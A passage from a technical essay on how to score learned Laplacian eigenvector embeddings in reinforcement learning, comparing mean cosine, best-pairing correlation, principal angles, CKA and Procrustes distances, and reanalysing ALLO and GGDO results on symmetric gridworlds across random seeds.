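expected SimGT = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d+1)/2)).

For d = 10 this is 24 / (1.772 × 52.34) = 0.259. The average of GDO's six scores is 0.249. Under this model, an average over ten coordinates and three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so nearly all such averages would fall between 0.19 and 0.33, and all six of GDO's scores do. They match what we would expect from a method with a perfect span and no preference among bases. The same calculation applies to SimRUN, because the relative rotation between two independent random rotations is also uniformly random.

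The chance level falls roughly as √(2/(πd)) as the embedding dimension d grows. For d = 2 it is 0.637, so the rotated copy's 0.707 is only slightly better than the score expected from a random rotation of its two coordinates. A SimGT of 0.25 would be ordinary for GDO at d = 10 but remarkably bad at d = 2.

The scores rule out an embedding unrelated to the eigenvectors, since ten random functions on GridRoom's 271 states would average about 0.05. Their agreement with 0.259 does not prove that GDO had found the correct span. If the ten coordinates were random orthonormal functions from the span of the first twelve eigenvectors, the expected score would be 0.235, which three runs cannot distinguish from 0.259.

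The Rayleigh–Ritz procedure would have shown, with little extra computation, whether GDO's embeddings scored low only because of their choice of basis. It uses the d-by-d matrix with entries ⟨f_j, Lf_k⟩, where the f_j are the learned coordinates. This matrix can be estimated from sampled transitions. If the coordinates are orthonormal and span the right functions, the matrix's eigenvectors give the rotation that turns them back into eigenvectors of L. For the corridor's copy, the matrix has 1.293 on the diagonal and −0.707 off it. Its eigenvalues are 0.586 and 2, and its eigenvectors undo the rotation exactly. If GDO's embeddings had still scored low after this step, rather than near 1, their span would have been wrong as well as their basis.

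The comparison is still relevant because the same paper later tests both losses on tasks that use one coordinate at a time. But GDO's low scores confirm a known property of the loss and are consistent with the small gaps from 2018.

### Matching by index or by best pairing

SimGT compares coordinate i only with eigenvector i. Research on hidden factors more often uses the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *ICE-BeeM* defines it by computing the correlation between every learned coordinate and every true factor, then finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation and reporting that average. The order of the factors is arbitrary in that field, so a score that depended on it would be meaningless.

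Applying MCC to Laplacian eigenvectors requires excluding the constant one, because correlation subtracts the mean, which reduces that eigenvector to zero. For the other eigenvectors, subtracting the mean also removes any constant offset in the learned coordinate, which cosine similarity would penalize.

Best pairing can raise the score for rotated coordinates as well as swapped ones. For two coordinates with the correct span, a random rotation scores 0.637 on average by index and 0.900 by best pairing. The corridor's copy, rotated by 45 degrees, scores 0.707 under both rules. This is slightly above average by index but the lowest possible score by best pairing, because any other angle brings each coordinate closer to one of the two eigenvectors.

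In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested MCC on artificial encoders whose relation to the true factors was controlled. When the factors were strongly correlated, encoders that mixed them still scored up to 0.97. This failure should not arise with exact eigenvectors, which are orthogonal, unless states are visited unequally often and the score ignores the weighting. Another of their findings does apply to eigenvectors. The MCC of an encoder with m random outputs, evaluated on n samples, grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), because the pairing selects the largest chance correlations. With ten outputs and 271 states, this is about 0.13, compared with 0.05 for matching by index.

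Matching by index has a justification specific to the Laplacian representation. The eigenvalues determine an order, and GGDO's theorem guarantees that order, so a test of the theorem should check it. Gomez and colleagues showed that a trained network can learn the order too. Every 20,000 steps, they randomly permuted the output coordinates of a network training with ALLO, and the index-matched cosine recovered each time. Best pairing is the better choice if the agent will use all the coordinates and never refers to them by number. Reporting both scores would distinguish swapped eigenvectors from mixed ones, which SimGT alone cannot do.

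### What an average can hide

Very different embeddings can have the same average cosine similarity over ten coordinates. PointMaze's 0.779 could mean that every coordinate is 39 degrees away from its eigenvector. It could also mean that eight coordinates have a cosine of 0.974 and the other two have changed places, in which case relabelling would make the embedding almost perfect. Even GridMaze's 0.962 could mean that two coordinates have been mixed by a 36-degree rotation while the other eight are exact. Wang and colleagues show pictures of all ten coordinates next to the ground truth but do not score them individually.

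Which coordinates are wrong matters as much as how many, because the early ones describe the large-scale layout. Gomez and colleagues later reported cosine similarity for each coordinate, using eleven coordinates instead of ten. In a grid of 32 rooms, GGDO averaged 0.986 but did poorly on the first two eigenvectors, which Gomez and colleagues consider the most relevant for exploration. The constant function can also inflate the average, because it is usually easy to learn and, with ten coordinates, contributes 0.1 to the score by itself.

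Small differences between eigenvalues cause the opposite problem, a low cosine for an embedding that is nearly as good as the exact one. Suppose two neighbouring eigenvalues differ by 0.001. With the default weights, rotating their eigenvectors by 45 degrees raises the GGDO loss by only 0.0005 but lowers both cosines from 1 to 0.707. Ryu and colleagues applied the mean cosine to the grids of Gomez and colleagues, and corrected for repeated eigenvalues by specifying in the scoring program which ones were equal. After this correction, the lowest scores came from large mazes and many-roomed grids whose eigenvalues were distinct but very close together. They concluded that a small cosine there does not necessarily mean that learning has failed. *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* (2026) averages the cosines of principal angles instead, so rotations within the span do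 not change its score.

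## A symmetric four-room grid: subspace and canonical-correlation distances

Gomez and colleagues report that ALLO, with positions as input, reached a mean absolute cosine above 0.99 on eleven of their twelve grids. The exception was GridRoomSym-4, a symmetric arrangement of four rooms, where ALLO scored 0.841 and GGDO scored 0.833, averaged over 60 random seeds. With pictures as input, the scores were 0.843 and 0.841. On GridRoom-4, which has four rooms but lacks the symmetry, ALLO scored 0.997.

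The table gives the position-input scores for these two grids and for GridRoom-1, a single open room. All networks had eleven outputs, including one for the constant function.

| Grid | ALLO | GGDO | Eleven smallest exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridRoomSym-4 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0, 0.0540, 0.0540, 0.1068, 0.4502, 0.4507, 0.4507, 0.4512, 0.4915, 0.4951, 0.4951 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0, 0.0490, 0.0576, 0.1122, 0.3905, 0.4420, 0.4531, 0.4585, 0.4787, 0.4917, 0.5209 |
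| GridRoom-1 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0, 0.0895, 0.0895, 0.1643, 0.2801, 0.2801, 0.3277, 0.3277, 0.4376, 0.4622, 0.4622 |

GridRoomSym-4 has three repeated eigenvalues among its first eleven, and GridRoom-4 has none. A repeated eigenvalue has many equally correct pairs of eigenvectors, so a network can learn a correct pair and still have a low cosine similarity to the pair the software computed. Repeated eigenvalues alone do not explain the low score, however, because both methods did very well on GridRoom-1, which has four.

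### Where the repeated eigenvalues come from

If a quarter turn maps a grid onto itself, an eigenvector that varies from left to right has a rotated copy that varies from top to bottom, with the same eigenvalue. Such ties come from symmetry and are otherwise rare. *Eigenvalue Gaps of the Laplacian of Random Graphs* (Christoffersen, Luh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if each pair of nodes is linked at random with a fixed probability, the Laplacian has no repeated eigenvalues with very high probability. But researchers tend to draw their test grids by hand, and those grids are often symmetric.

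GridRoomSym-4 also has nearly equal eigenvalues, probably because the doorways connect its rooms only weakly. Any pattern that fits one room can appear in all four, and the copies can combine in four ways: with the same sign, with alternating signs round the ring of rooms, and in two intermediate ways whose eigenvalues are equal by symmetry. The spectrum fits this account, with a constant pattern in each room giving 0, 0.0540 twice and 0.1068, and a pattern that varies within the room giving 0.4502, 0.4507 twice and 0.4512. The last three eigenvalues look like the start of another group of four whose final member is just beyond the cut-off.

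### What a random basis would score

If a network learns the right plane for a repeated pair but picks its own basis, its two coordinates differ from the software's by some angle θ, and both have an absolute cosine of |cos θ|. The average over all angles is 2/π, or 0.637. With three such pairs and five other coordinates learned perfectly, the expected score is

(5 + 6 × 0.637) / 11 = 0.80.

This is close to the reported 0.84 and 0.83, but it probably doesn't explain them. The reported averages have standard errors of about 0.01, which puts them roughly three to four standard errors above 0.80. The calculation also assumes that the networks separated 0.4502 from 0.4507 without error.

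GridRoom-1 is a more serious problem. Its eigenvalues match those of an empty 15-by-15 room under the discounted Laplacian with γ = 0.9, where each eigenvector is a cosine wave across the room multiplied by a cosine wave down it. Some eigenvalues repeat in pairs because swapping the two directions turns one eigenvector in a pair into the other. If the basis for each of the four pairs were random in every seed, the expected score would be 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds, but the actual standard deviation was 0.0003.

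The theory of ALLO gives no reason for a network to learn the software's basis. In the proof by Gomez and colleagues, any basis of a repeated eigenvalue's plane can be an equilibrium. Their stability theorem does not cover repeated eigenvalues, because the test for stability is then inconclusive. A network that receives positions might tend to learn waves parallel to the walls, but the software would have to return the same waves in all four pairs. ALLO also scored 0.991 on GridRoom-1 with pictures as input.

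More likely, the scoring program corrected for exact ties. It could have done this by replacing the cosine with the length of the coordinate's projection onto the whole plane, which is 1 for any correct basis. GridRoom-1 would then score close to 1. On GridRoomSym-4, however, such a program would treat 0.4502, 0.4507 and 0.4512 as different eigenvalues, even if training had mixed their four eigenvectors.

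The expected score under this hypothesis is easy to work out. For a random direction in four dimensions, the average absolute cosine with one fixed eigenvector is 0.424, by the formula given earlier for random rotations. The average length of its projection onto a fixed plane is 2/3, because the squared length is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With the other seven coordinates correct, the score is

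(7 + 2 × 0.424 + 2 × 0.667) / 11 = 0.835.

All four reported averages lie between 0.833 and 0.843. The spread across seeds fits this model less well than the averages do. The reported standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.09, while the model predicts about 0.05. Some runs may have separated the four eigenvectors better than a random rotation would.

The cause has not been established. Gomez and colleagues do not mention a correction for repeated eigenvalues when describing their experiments. Ryu and colleagues, who built on the same code, do correct for them, but do not say whether they added the correction or it was already in the code. The result for GridRoomSym-4 is therefore weak evidence against either training loss. Determining whether the networks had learned the right functions would require a score that does not depend on the choice of basis.

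### Principal angles

Let the d columns of E be the exact eigenvectors, and let the d columns of U be an orthonormal basis for the span of the learned embedding. The singular values of the d-by-d matrix UᵀE lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θ_d. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any function in one span and any function in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between functions orthogonal to those already chosen from their respective spans.

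For the corridor's rotated copy, without the constant function, UᵀE is

```
0.707   0.707
0.707  -0.707
```

This matrix is orthogonal, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. The mean absolute cosine is 0.707 because it uses only the matrix's diagonal.

Several scores summarise the angles in one number.

| Score | Formula | Value for equal spans |
|---|---|---|
| Projection distance | ‖UUᵀ − EEᵀ‖ = √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ) | 0 |
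| Normalised subspace distance | 1 − ‖UᵀE‖²/d = (1/d) Σ sin²θᵢ | 0 |
| Grassmann distance | √(Σ θᵢ²) | 0 |
| Mean canonical correlation | (1/d) Σ cos θᵢ | 1 |

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix UUᵀ projects any function to the nearest function in the span. It is the same for every orthonormal basis of that span, so the projection distance can be computed without matching coordinates. If the agent visits some states more often than others, every inner product in these formulas must be weighted by visit frequency.

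The scores weight many small errors and one large error differently. Ten angles of 10 degrees give a normalised subspace distance of 0.03 and a Grassmann distance of 0.55, while one right angle and nine zeros give 0.10 and 1.57. The normalised distance squares the sines, which reduces the contribution of small errors, so a value of 0.03 does not mean a three per cent error in each coordinate. Listing the angles avoids this problem and takes little space when d is about ten.

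Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the learned coordinates and a weighted sum of the exact ones that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. If every column has mean zero, the correlations are the cosines of the principal angles. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), a variant designed for comparing neural networks, first discards the directions in which each representation varies least, typically keeping enough directions to account for 99 per cent of the variance.

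SVCCA's first step keeps all ten exact eigenvectors, because they have the same length and dropping any one would lose 10 per cent of the variance. The learned embedding, however, may contain a coordinate that the penalty in GDO or GGDO has nearly erased. Ordinary CCA would count that coordinate in full, as the SVD step in the 2018 score does, but SVCCA would probably remove it. An average over the remaining directions would then hide the missing eigenvector, so the sum should still be divided by d.

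### Centring and the constant function

Like MCC, CCA subtracts the mean from every coordinate, which removes the constant eigenvector. If a learned coordinate is only approximately constant, centring leaves a small remainder, which CCA rescales as if it were a real direction. To avoid this, the experimenter can either keep the constant function in both the learned and exact sets and skip the centring, or remove it from both and centre the rest.

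Centring can change the score. Suppose a learned coordinate is the corridor's second eigenvector plus an equal amount of the constant function. Its cosine with the second eigenvector is 0.707 before centring and 1 after. If the embedding also has a constant coordinate, the offset doesn't change the span, and all the uncentred principal angles are zero too. If it doesn't, an agent that uses weighted sums of the coordinates can still correct the offset by adding a bias term, and the offset has no effect on distances between states.

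Including the constant also dilutes errors. If one of the ten non-constant directions is completely wrong, the normalised subspace distance is 0.100 without the constant and 0.091 with a perfect constant coordinate included. In the corridor, the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

### Procrustes distance and CKA

Principal angles are unchanged by any invertible mixing of the coordinates, including unequal stretching. Two other common scores are unchanged by rotation but change under such stretching. Both compare a learned matrix A with a reference matrix B without orthonormalising either.

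The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the distance that remains after the best possible rotation of one matrix onto the other. With both matrices scaled to Frobenius norm 1, it equals √(2 − 2s), where s is the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖),

computed on centred columns. It is the cosine between two tables, AAᵀ and BBᵀ, that list the inner product of every pair of states. If both embeddings have orthonormal columns, neither score adds information to the principal angles: s is the mean canonical correlation, and CKA is 1 minus the normalised subspace distance.

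The metrics give different results on the corridor. The table leaves out the constant function and uses the unscaled second and third eigenvectors as the reference. The rescaled embedding divides each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, as Shehmar and colleagues do to approximate commute times.

| Coordinates | Mean absolute cosine | Principal angles | Normalised subspace distance | CKA | Procrustes distance |
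|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 2nd and 3rd | 1 | 0°, 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated copy | 0.707 | 0°, 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact, rescaled | 1 | 0°, 0° | 0 | 0.877 | 0.288 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.5 | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0 | 0°, 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rotated copy scores perfectly on every metric except the cosine. The rescaled embedding scores perfectly on the cosine and the subspace distance, but not on Procrustes distance or CKA, which are sensitive to the change in its geometry. Those two metrics suit an agent that uses distances between states, provided that the reference has the scaling the agent needs. The last two rows have the same scores on every metric except the cosine, although their GDO gaps differ by a factor of two.

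CKA can miss errors when the coordinates have very different lengths, because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. For example, one embedding of GridRoomSym-4 might use the ten non-constant eigenvectors, each divided by the square root of its eigenvalue, and another might replace the last seven with functions outside the correct span, scaled in the same way. CKA between the two embeddings is still 0.96, while the normalised subspace distance is 0.7. CKA might be the better measure for reward shaping, since the three long coordinates dominate the distances, but it is a poor test of whether a network has learned all ten eigenvectors.

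### Scoring block by block

A subspace distance over the whole embedding forgives too much for some purposes. On GridRoomSym-4 it would excuse a harmless rotation within the pair at 0.0540, and it would equally excuse a mixture of that pair with the eigenvectors near 0.45, which are not interchangeable with it. An experimenter who wants the individual eigenvectors, as far as the matrix determines them, can apply the subspace idea to each repeated eigenvalue separately:

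1. Compute the exact eigenvalues in increasing order, up to at least the one after the cut-off.
2. Start a new block wherever the step from one eigenvalue to the next exceeds a tolerance.
3. Check that the cut-off falls between two blocks.
4. Scale every learned coordinate to length one. For each block, collect the learned coordinates with its indices in a matrix U_B and the exact eigenvectors in E_B.
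5. Add up the singular values of U_BᵀE_B over all blocks and divide by d.

The sum of a block's singular values is the largest total cosine that any rotation within the block can achieve, so the procedure is equivalent to aligning each block by Procrustes and then taking the ordinary mean cosine. The result is the mean absolute cosine if every block has one member, and the mean canonical correlation if a single block contains everything and the learned coordinates are orthonormal. Step 4 deliberately does not orthonormalise the coordinates, so two identical coordinates in a block of two score at most 0.707. Measuring each one's projection onto the plane spanned by the block's eigenvectors could give both a perfect score.

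A tolerance just above rounding error joins only exactly equal eigenvalues, so it splits the four near 0.45 into three blocks. An absolute tolerance of 0.001 joins all four, but on GridRoom-64, a grid of 64 rooms, it would also merge the six smallest eigenvalues, which run from 0 to 0.0021. A tolerance of half a per cent of the eigenvalue avoids both problems. Reporting the score at two tolerances would show how much of a low cosine comes from near-ties.

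Larger embeddings of symmetric grids need some such correction. In an empty 15-by-15 room, 44 of the first 50 eigenvectors belong to repeated eigenvalues, and a correct embedding that used random bases for those eigenspaces would have a mean cosine of about 0.68 without correction. On GridRoom-1 with 50 coordinates, Ryu and colleagues report 0.953 for their method after correcting for repeated eigenvalues.

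Ryu and colleagues also ran experiments on quantum mechanics, where exactly tied eigenvalues are typical. The eigenvalues of a two-dimensional hydrogen atom come in groups of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the team trained 16 networks, one for each function in these four groups. They reported the angle for each function, the subspace distance within each group and the relative eigenvalue error, over ten runs. For a two-dimensional harmonic oscillator, they show the learned functions before and after Procrustes alignment with the exact ones, and the aligned functions match closely. They used 16 functions for the atom and 28 for the oscillator, and both sets contain only complete groups.

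Research on streaming PCA, where data arrive in small batches, uses a stricter score called the longest correct eigenvector streak. It counts how many coordinates in a row, starting from the first, lie within a fixed angle of their eigenvectors. This score suits methods that learn eigenvectors in order, such as *EigenGame* (2020). That paper treats each eigenvector as a player in a game and proves that the leading eigenvectors are the game's unique strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. If two eigenvectors shared an eigenvalue, a player could rotate within their plane without doing worse, so the equilibrium would no longer be strict.

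The streak can be short even for a correct embedding when eigenvalues repeat. On GridRoomSym-4 the second and third eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, so with a tolerance of 22.5 degrees, three out of four correct embeddings in random bases would stop at a streak of one. The streak can instead count complete blocks of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, using the largest principal angle of each block.

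### How much a gap protects

The Davis–Kahan theorem explains why single eigenvectors are so much less stable than the subspaces that contain them. Suppose sampling error changes the exact Laplacian L to L + H, and let ‖H‖₂ be the largest absolute eigenvalue of the symmetric matrix H. One version of the theorem bounds the angle between the i-th eigenvectors of the two matrices by

sin θ ≤ 2‖H‖₂ / min(λᵢ − λᵢ₋₁, λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ).

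For the span of the first d eigenvectors, the largest principal angle satisfies

sin θ_max ≤ 2‖H‖₂ / (λ_{d+1} − λ_d).

A single eigenvector therefore needs a gap on both sides, whereas the span needs only the gap at its cut-off, so ties and near-ties inside the span do not matter. For a block in the middle of the spectrum, the relevant gap is the smaller of its distances to the eigenvalues just below and just above it.

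On GridRoomSym-4, with an error of 0.0001, the eigenvector at 0.4502 can rotate by up to 24 degrees under the bound, because the nearest eigenvalue is only 0.0005 away. The bound for the block of four eigenvectors from 0.4502 to 0.4512 is 0.3 degrees, because the nearest eigenvalue outside the block is 0.4915. For a single eigenvector from a pair with equal eigenvalues, the gap is zero and the theorem gives no bound.

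The same contrast appears in the documentation of ncut-pytorch, a library for spectral clustering, which describes training an encoder with a loss that averages squared projection distances at several values of d. The gradient divides by differences between eigenvalues inside the span and eigenvalues outside it, but never by differences between two eigenvalues inside it, so ties inside the span don't cause division by zero.

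The bound describes the worst case, and small gaps do not always produce low cosines. GridRoom-64 has eigenvalues of 0.0020 and 0.0021, which are closer together than those in the difficult block of GridRoomSym-4, yet ALLO averaged 0.992 on GridRoom-64. Relative to the eigenvalues, however, the gap is larger on GridRoom-64, at 5 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent on GridRoomSym-4. Training estimates the Laplacian's effect on a coordinate from how much the coordinate changes between successive states, and very smooth functions change little. The sampling error that acts on the smoothest eigenvectors may therefore be far smaller than ‖H‖₂. The theorem also covers only the exact eigenvectors of the changed matrix, and a network adds its own approximation error.

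### Where a subspace score breaks down

A subspace distance requires a well-defined target. GridRoom-1 has one at d = 11, since the next eigenvalue of a 15-by-15 room is 0.489, clearly above 0.462. At d = 10 the cut-off would split the last pair. One correct embedding could then include the wave across the room and another the wave down it, with a principal angle of 90 degrees between their subspaces. A correct network could therefore have a normalised subspace distance of up to 0.1 from the eigenvectors the software returned.

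The simplest remedy is to choose a different d. If that is impossible, one can instead check that the learned span contains the nine eigenvectors below the split pair and lies inside the span of those nine plus the pair. Principal angles between subspaces of different dimensions can test both conditions.

On GridRoomSym-4, eleven coordinates is an awkward choice, even though cutting there doesn't separate equal eigenvalues. If the last group of eigenvalues is evenly spaced, the twelfth is about 0.499, only 0.004 above the eleventh. Cutting after four coordinates would leave a gap of 0.34, and cutting after eight would leave a gap of 0.04.

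A good subspace score also becomes easier to get as d approaches the number of states n. A random d-dimensional span has an expected normalised distance of 1 − d/n from the correct one. This is 0.96 for ten coordinates on a grid of 271 states, so a low distance there is unlikely to arise by chance. Gomez and colleagues report that GridMaze-7 has only eleven states, and they trained eleven outputs on it. Any linearly independent outputs then span the whole space, so all the principal angles are zero and the score is perfect regardless of what the network has learned, as with the GDO gap at d = n.

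GGDO's mean absolute cosine on GridMaze-7 was only 0.296. Its estimates for eight of the ten non-zero eigenvalues were 0.0000, which suggests that those coordinates had shrunk to almost zero. Orthonormalising the outputs would scale even rounding noise to unit length, and the subspace distance could still be zero.

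## Twelve gridworlds: averages, random seeds and tuning against the answer

Gomez and colleagues compared ALLO with GGDO on twelve grids, including GridRoomSym-4. ALLO had the higher average on every grid. On the other eleven, ALLO scored above 0.99 with positions as input, while GGDO's mean absolute cosine ranged from 0.296 to 0.999. The averages do not show why GGDO scored lower, and the cause differs from grid to grid.

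### How ALLO works

Gomez and colleagues built ALLO from GDO by adding stop-gradients, dual variables and a penalty that grows during training.

A stop-gradient makes the training software treat a quantity as constant when it works out how to adjust the network. GDO's penalty has a term for every pair of coordinates that should be at right angles, and normally both coordinates move to reduce it. ALLO applies a stop-gradient to the earlier coordinate in each pair, so only the later one moves. The first coordinate therefore trains as if it were alone and settles on the smoothest eigenvector. Each later coordinate has to stay at right angles only to the ones before it.

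In the corridor's rotated copy, for example, multiplying the second coordinate by L gives 1.293 times that coordinate minus 0.707 times the third. If the constraint between the two coordinates acts on both, it can cancel the second term, and the copy stays as it is. With the stop-gradient, no constraint on the second coordinate involves the third, so the term remains and gradient descent adds a little of the third coordinate to the second. The two coordinates are the difference and the sum of the two exact eigenvectors, so this addition turns the second coordinate towards the exact second eigenvector.

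The dual variables deal with a different fault, the shortening of coordinates under a fixed penalty. The full objective is

Σ ⟨f_j, Lf_j⟩ + Σ β_jk (⟨f_j, [f_k]⟩ − δ_jk) + b Σ (⟨f_j, [f_k]⟩ − δ_jk)²,

where square brackets mark a stop-gradient and the last two sums run over pairs with k ≤ j. The penalty strength is now b, and β_jk is a dual variable, a number that training adjusts alongside the network. The network's weights change to lower the objective, while the dual variables change to raise it. If a coordinate is too short, its own dual variable β_jj keeps falling until it offsets the smoothness term's pull towards zero. This happens at β_jj = −2λ_j, when the coordinate has length one. The dual variables thus provide eigenvalue estimates as well, which the next section examines.

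The coefficient b also rises during training, by an amount proportional to the squared constraint errors. The experimenter sets the rate.

Any selection of eigenvectors is an equilibrium of training, but only those with the smallest eigenvalues, in the right order, form a stable one. Suppose the corridor's second and third eigenvectors have changed places. If a small amount of the smoother one is added to the coordinate that should contain it, that amount grows at a rate of 2 × (2 − 0.586) = 2.83, so the swap is unstable. In general, the rate is twice the difference between the two eigenvalues. The correctly ordered solution is stable if b exceeds 2, the largest possible difference between eigenvalues of the Laplacians the paper considers.

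When two eigenvalues are equal, the rate is zero, so the theorem does not cover this case. When they are close but not equal, the theorem holds but the correction is slow. In GridRoom-64, the second and third eigenvalues are 0.0004 and 0.0010, which gives a rate of only 0.0012. The theorem also applies only near an equilibrium, and it assumes that the value at each state can change independently, but a network's weights affect many states at once. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that this could move the solution or even make it unstable.

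### Sixty seeds per grid

The grids range from GridMaze-7, with 11 states, to GridRoom-64, with 1,088. For each grid, Gomez and colleagues collected a million transitions from a uniformly random policy, starting from uniformly random states. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units and eleven outputs. They repeated every training run with 60 random seeds, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over three runs. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices. The table gives results for eight of the grids, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

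| Grid | ALLO | GGDO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 0.9996 (0.0002) | 0.2959 (0.0159) | below 0.001 |
| GridMaze-9 | 0.9989 (0.0007) | 0.3755 (0.0081) | below 0.001 |
| GridRoom-64 | 0.9917 (0.0059) | 0.7617 (0.0834) | below 0.001 |
| GridMaze-32 | 0.9908 (0.0161) | 0.8014 (0.0901) | below 0.001 |
| GridRoom-4 | 0.9965 (0.0052) | 0.9073 (0.0063) | below 0.001 |
| GridMaze-19 | 0.9989 (0.0006) | 0.9936 (0.0185) | 0.015 |
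| GridRoom-1 | 0.9912 (0.0003) | 0.9906 (0.0003) | below 0.001 |
| GridMaze-17 | 0.9994 (0.0002) | 0.9993 (0.0003) | 0.262 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage for ALLO at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good on average. Gomez and colleagues called a difference significant when the p-value was below 0.01, as it was on nine of the twelve grids.

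The nine significant differences include both large and trivial ones. On GridRoom-1 the difference is 0.0006. If every coordinate were equally far off, that would mean an error of 7.6 degrees rather than 7.9, which is probably too small a change to matter to any agent. It is significant only because the scores barely vary between seeds. The difference on GridMaze-19 is almost nine times as large but is not significant, because GGDO's runs vary more there. On GridRoom-16 a difference of 0.001 is significant. The practical case for ALLO rests on the six significant differences that exceed 0.05.

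Running more seeds also cannot show how a method will do on a new grid. For that question the sample size is twelve, and it is more useful to know that ALLO had the higher average on all twelve grids. If the methods were equally good, this would happen in about one of every 4,000 such comparisons.

### Missing coordinates and mixed coordinates

GGDO scored 0.296 on GridMaze-7 with a standard deviation of only 0.016 across seeds, which suggests a systematic fault rather than a random rotation of the embedding. By the formula given earlier, randomly rotating eleven correct coordinates would give a similar average score, 0.246, but single runs would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

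The fault is probably the eight vanished coordinates that the previous section described. The other three, if correct, would give a score of 0.273 on their own. The same reasoning works for two more grids:

| Grid | Vanished coordinates | Score if the rest are exact | GGDO's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMaze-7 | 8 | 0.273 | 0.296 |
| GridMaze-9 | 7 | 0.364 | 0.376 |
| GridRoom-4 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.907 |

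In all three grids, the vanished coordinates are exactly those whose eigenvalue is above 0.5. None of the other nine grids has an eigenvalue above 0.5 among its first eleven. The shrinkage formula given earlier for GDO predicts a cut-off, but puts it at 4 for the value of b that Gomez and colleagues used, so their code may scale the two terms differently. Either way, a penalty a few times stronger should have kept all eleven coordinates.

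GGDO's worst failures are weak evidence about the problem that ALLO's stop-gradients address, because the comparison used a growing penalty for ALLO and a fixed one for GGDO. Gomez and colleagues trained GGDO with a growing penalty in a separate experiment, but only on GridMaze-19, where GGDO already scored well with a fixed one.

GridRoom-64 and GridMaze-32 fit the intended explanation better. GGDO's standard deviations there are 0.083 and 0.090, so the result depends on the seed, and Gomez and colleagues found errors in the smoothest eigenvectors. In a picture of the second to seventh coordinates on GridRoom-64, GGDO's have extra peaks and troughs in irregular places, as mixtures of eigenvectors would. Such mixing barely affects GGDO's loss, since rotating the second and third eigenvectors of GridRoom-64 by 45 degrees raises it by 0.0003.

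ALLO averaged 0.992 on the same grid, although its theorem also predicts only a slow correction there. The experiment on GridMaze-19 suggests that the stop-gradients and the growing penalty helped ALLO learn the eigenvectors. Starting from b = 0.1, Gomez and colleagues removed components one at a time and tried several growth rates for the penalty. When the penalty did not grow, training did not reach the true eigenvectors. The stop-gradients made the most difference when the penalty grew slowly or not at all. Removing the dual variables left the cosine unchanged. Gomez and colleagues conjecture that the dual variables stabilise training in larger environments, but they did not test this.

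### When some runs collapse

Gomez and colleagues repeated the comparison using images with one pixel per tile as input. They added two convolutional layers before the same network and kept all other settings. They also replaced GridRoom-64 with GridMaze-11 and averaged each result over 50 to 60 seeds. ALLO again had the higher average on all twelve grids, but only seven differences were significant. It recovered the eigenvectors almost perfectly on six grids, compared with eleven before.

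On GridMaze-32, ALLO averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Gomez and colleagues looked at the grids with imperfect scores and found that the network had recovered the eigenvectors with some seeds, while with others its output had collapsed to a constant. The average over such runs can be far from the score of any single run.

A simple model shows how far collapse explains the pixel scores. In this model, each run either matches the method's average score with position inputs or collapses completely, making all eleven outputs constant. In a collapsed run, the first output has a cosine of 1 with the constant eigenvector and the other ten have a cosine of 0 with theirs, so the run scores 1/11, or 0.091. The mean pixel score then determines the share of good runs, which in turn gives a predicted standard deviation.

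| Method and grid | Mean | Implied share of good runs | Predicted standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLO, GridMaze-19 | 0.979 | 98% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ALLO, GridMaze-26 | 0.933 | 93% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| ALLO, GridRoom-32 | 0.907 | 90% | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| GGDO, GridRoom-16 | 0.784 | 76% | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GGDO, GridRoom-1 | 0.711 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GGDO, GridRoom-32 | 0.380 | 32% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
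| ALLO, GridMaze-32 | 0.620 | 59% | 0.44 | 0.31 |

A mixture of perfect and collapsed runs fits every row except the last, GridMaze-32. The scores there vary too little, so many runs must have scored somewhere in between.

The fit also affects how to interpret GGDO's scores. Gomez and colleagues report that with pictures GGDO often missed the smoothest non-constant eigenvector, for instance on GridRoom-1 and GridRoom-16, and they take this as evidence that it does not scale to more complex settings. They attribute ALLO's failures to settings carried over from the earlier network, which may have caused divergence "unrelated to ALLO". But a collapsed run misses every non-constant eigenvector, including the smoothest. If about 30 per cent of GGDO's runs on GridRoom-1 collapsed, the carried-over settings might be responsible there too. GGDO does seem to collapse more often, since ALLO scored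 0.991 on that grid with almost no variation, but this difference in reliability is only weak evidence about rotated eigenvectors.

Reporting the share of runs above a threshold, or plotting every run, would separate the two faults. Detecting a rare collapse takes many seeds. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failure is 73 per cent with three runs, 35 per cent with ten, and 0.2 per cent with sixty.

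### Choosing settings with the answer in hand

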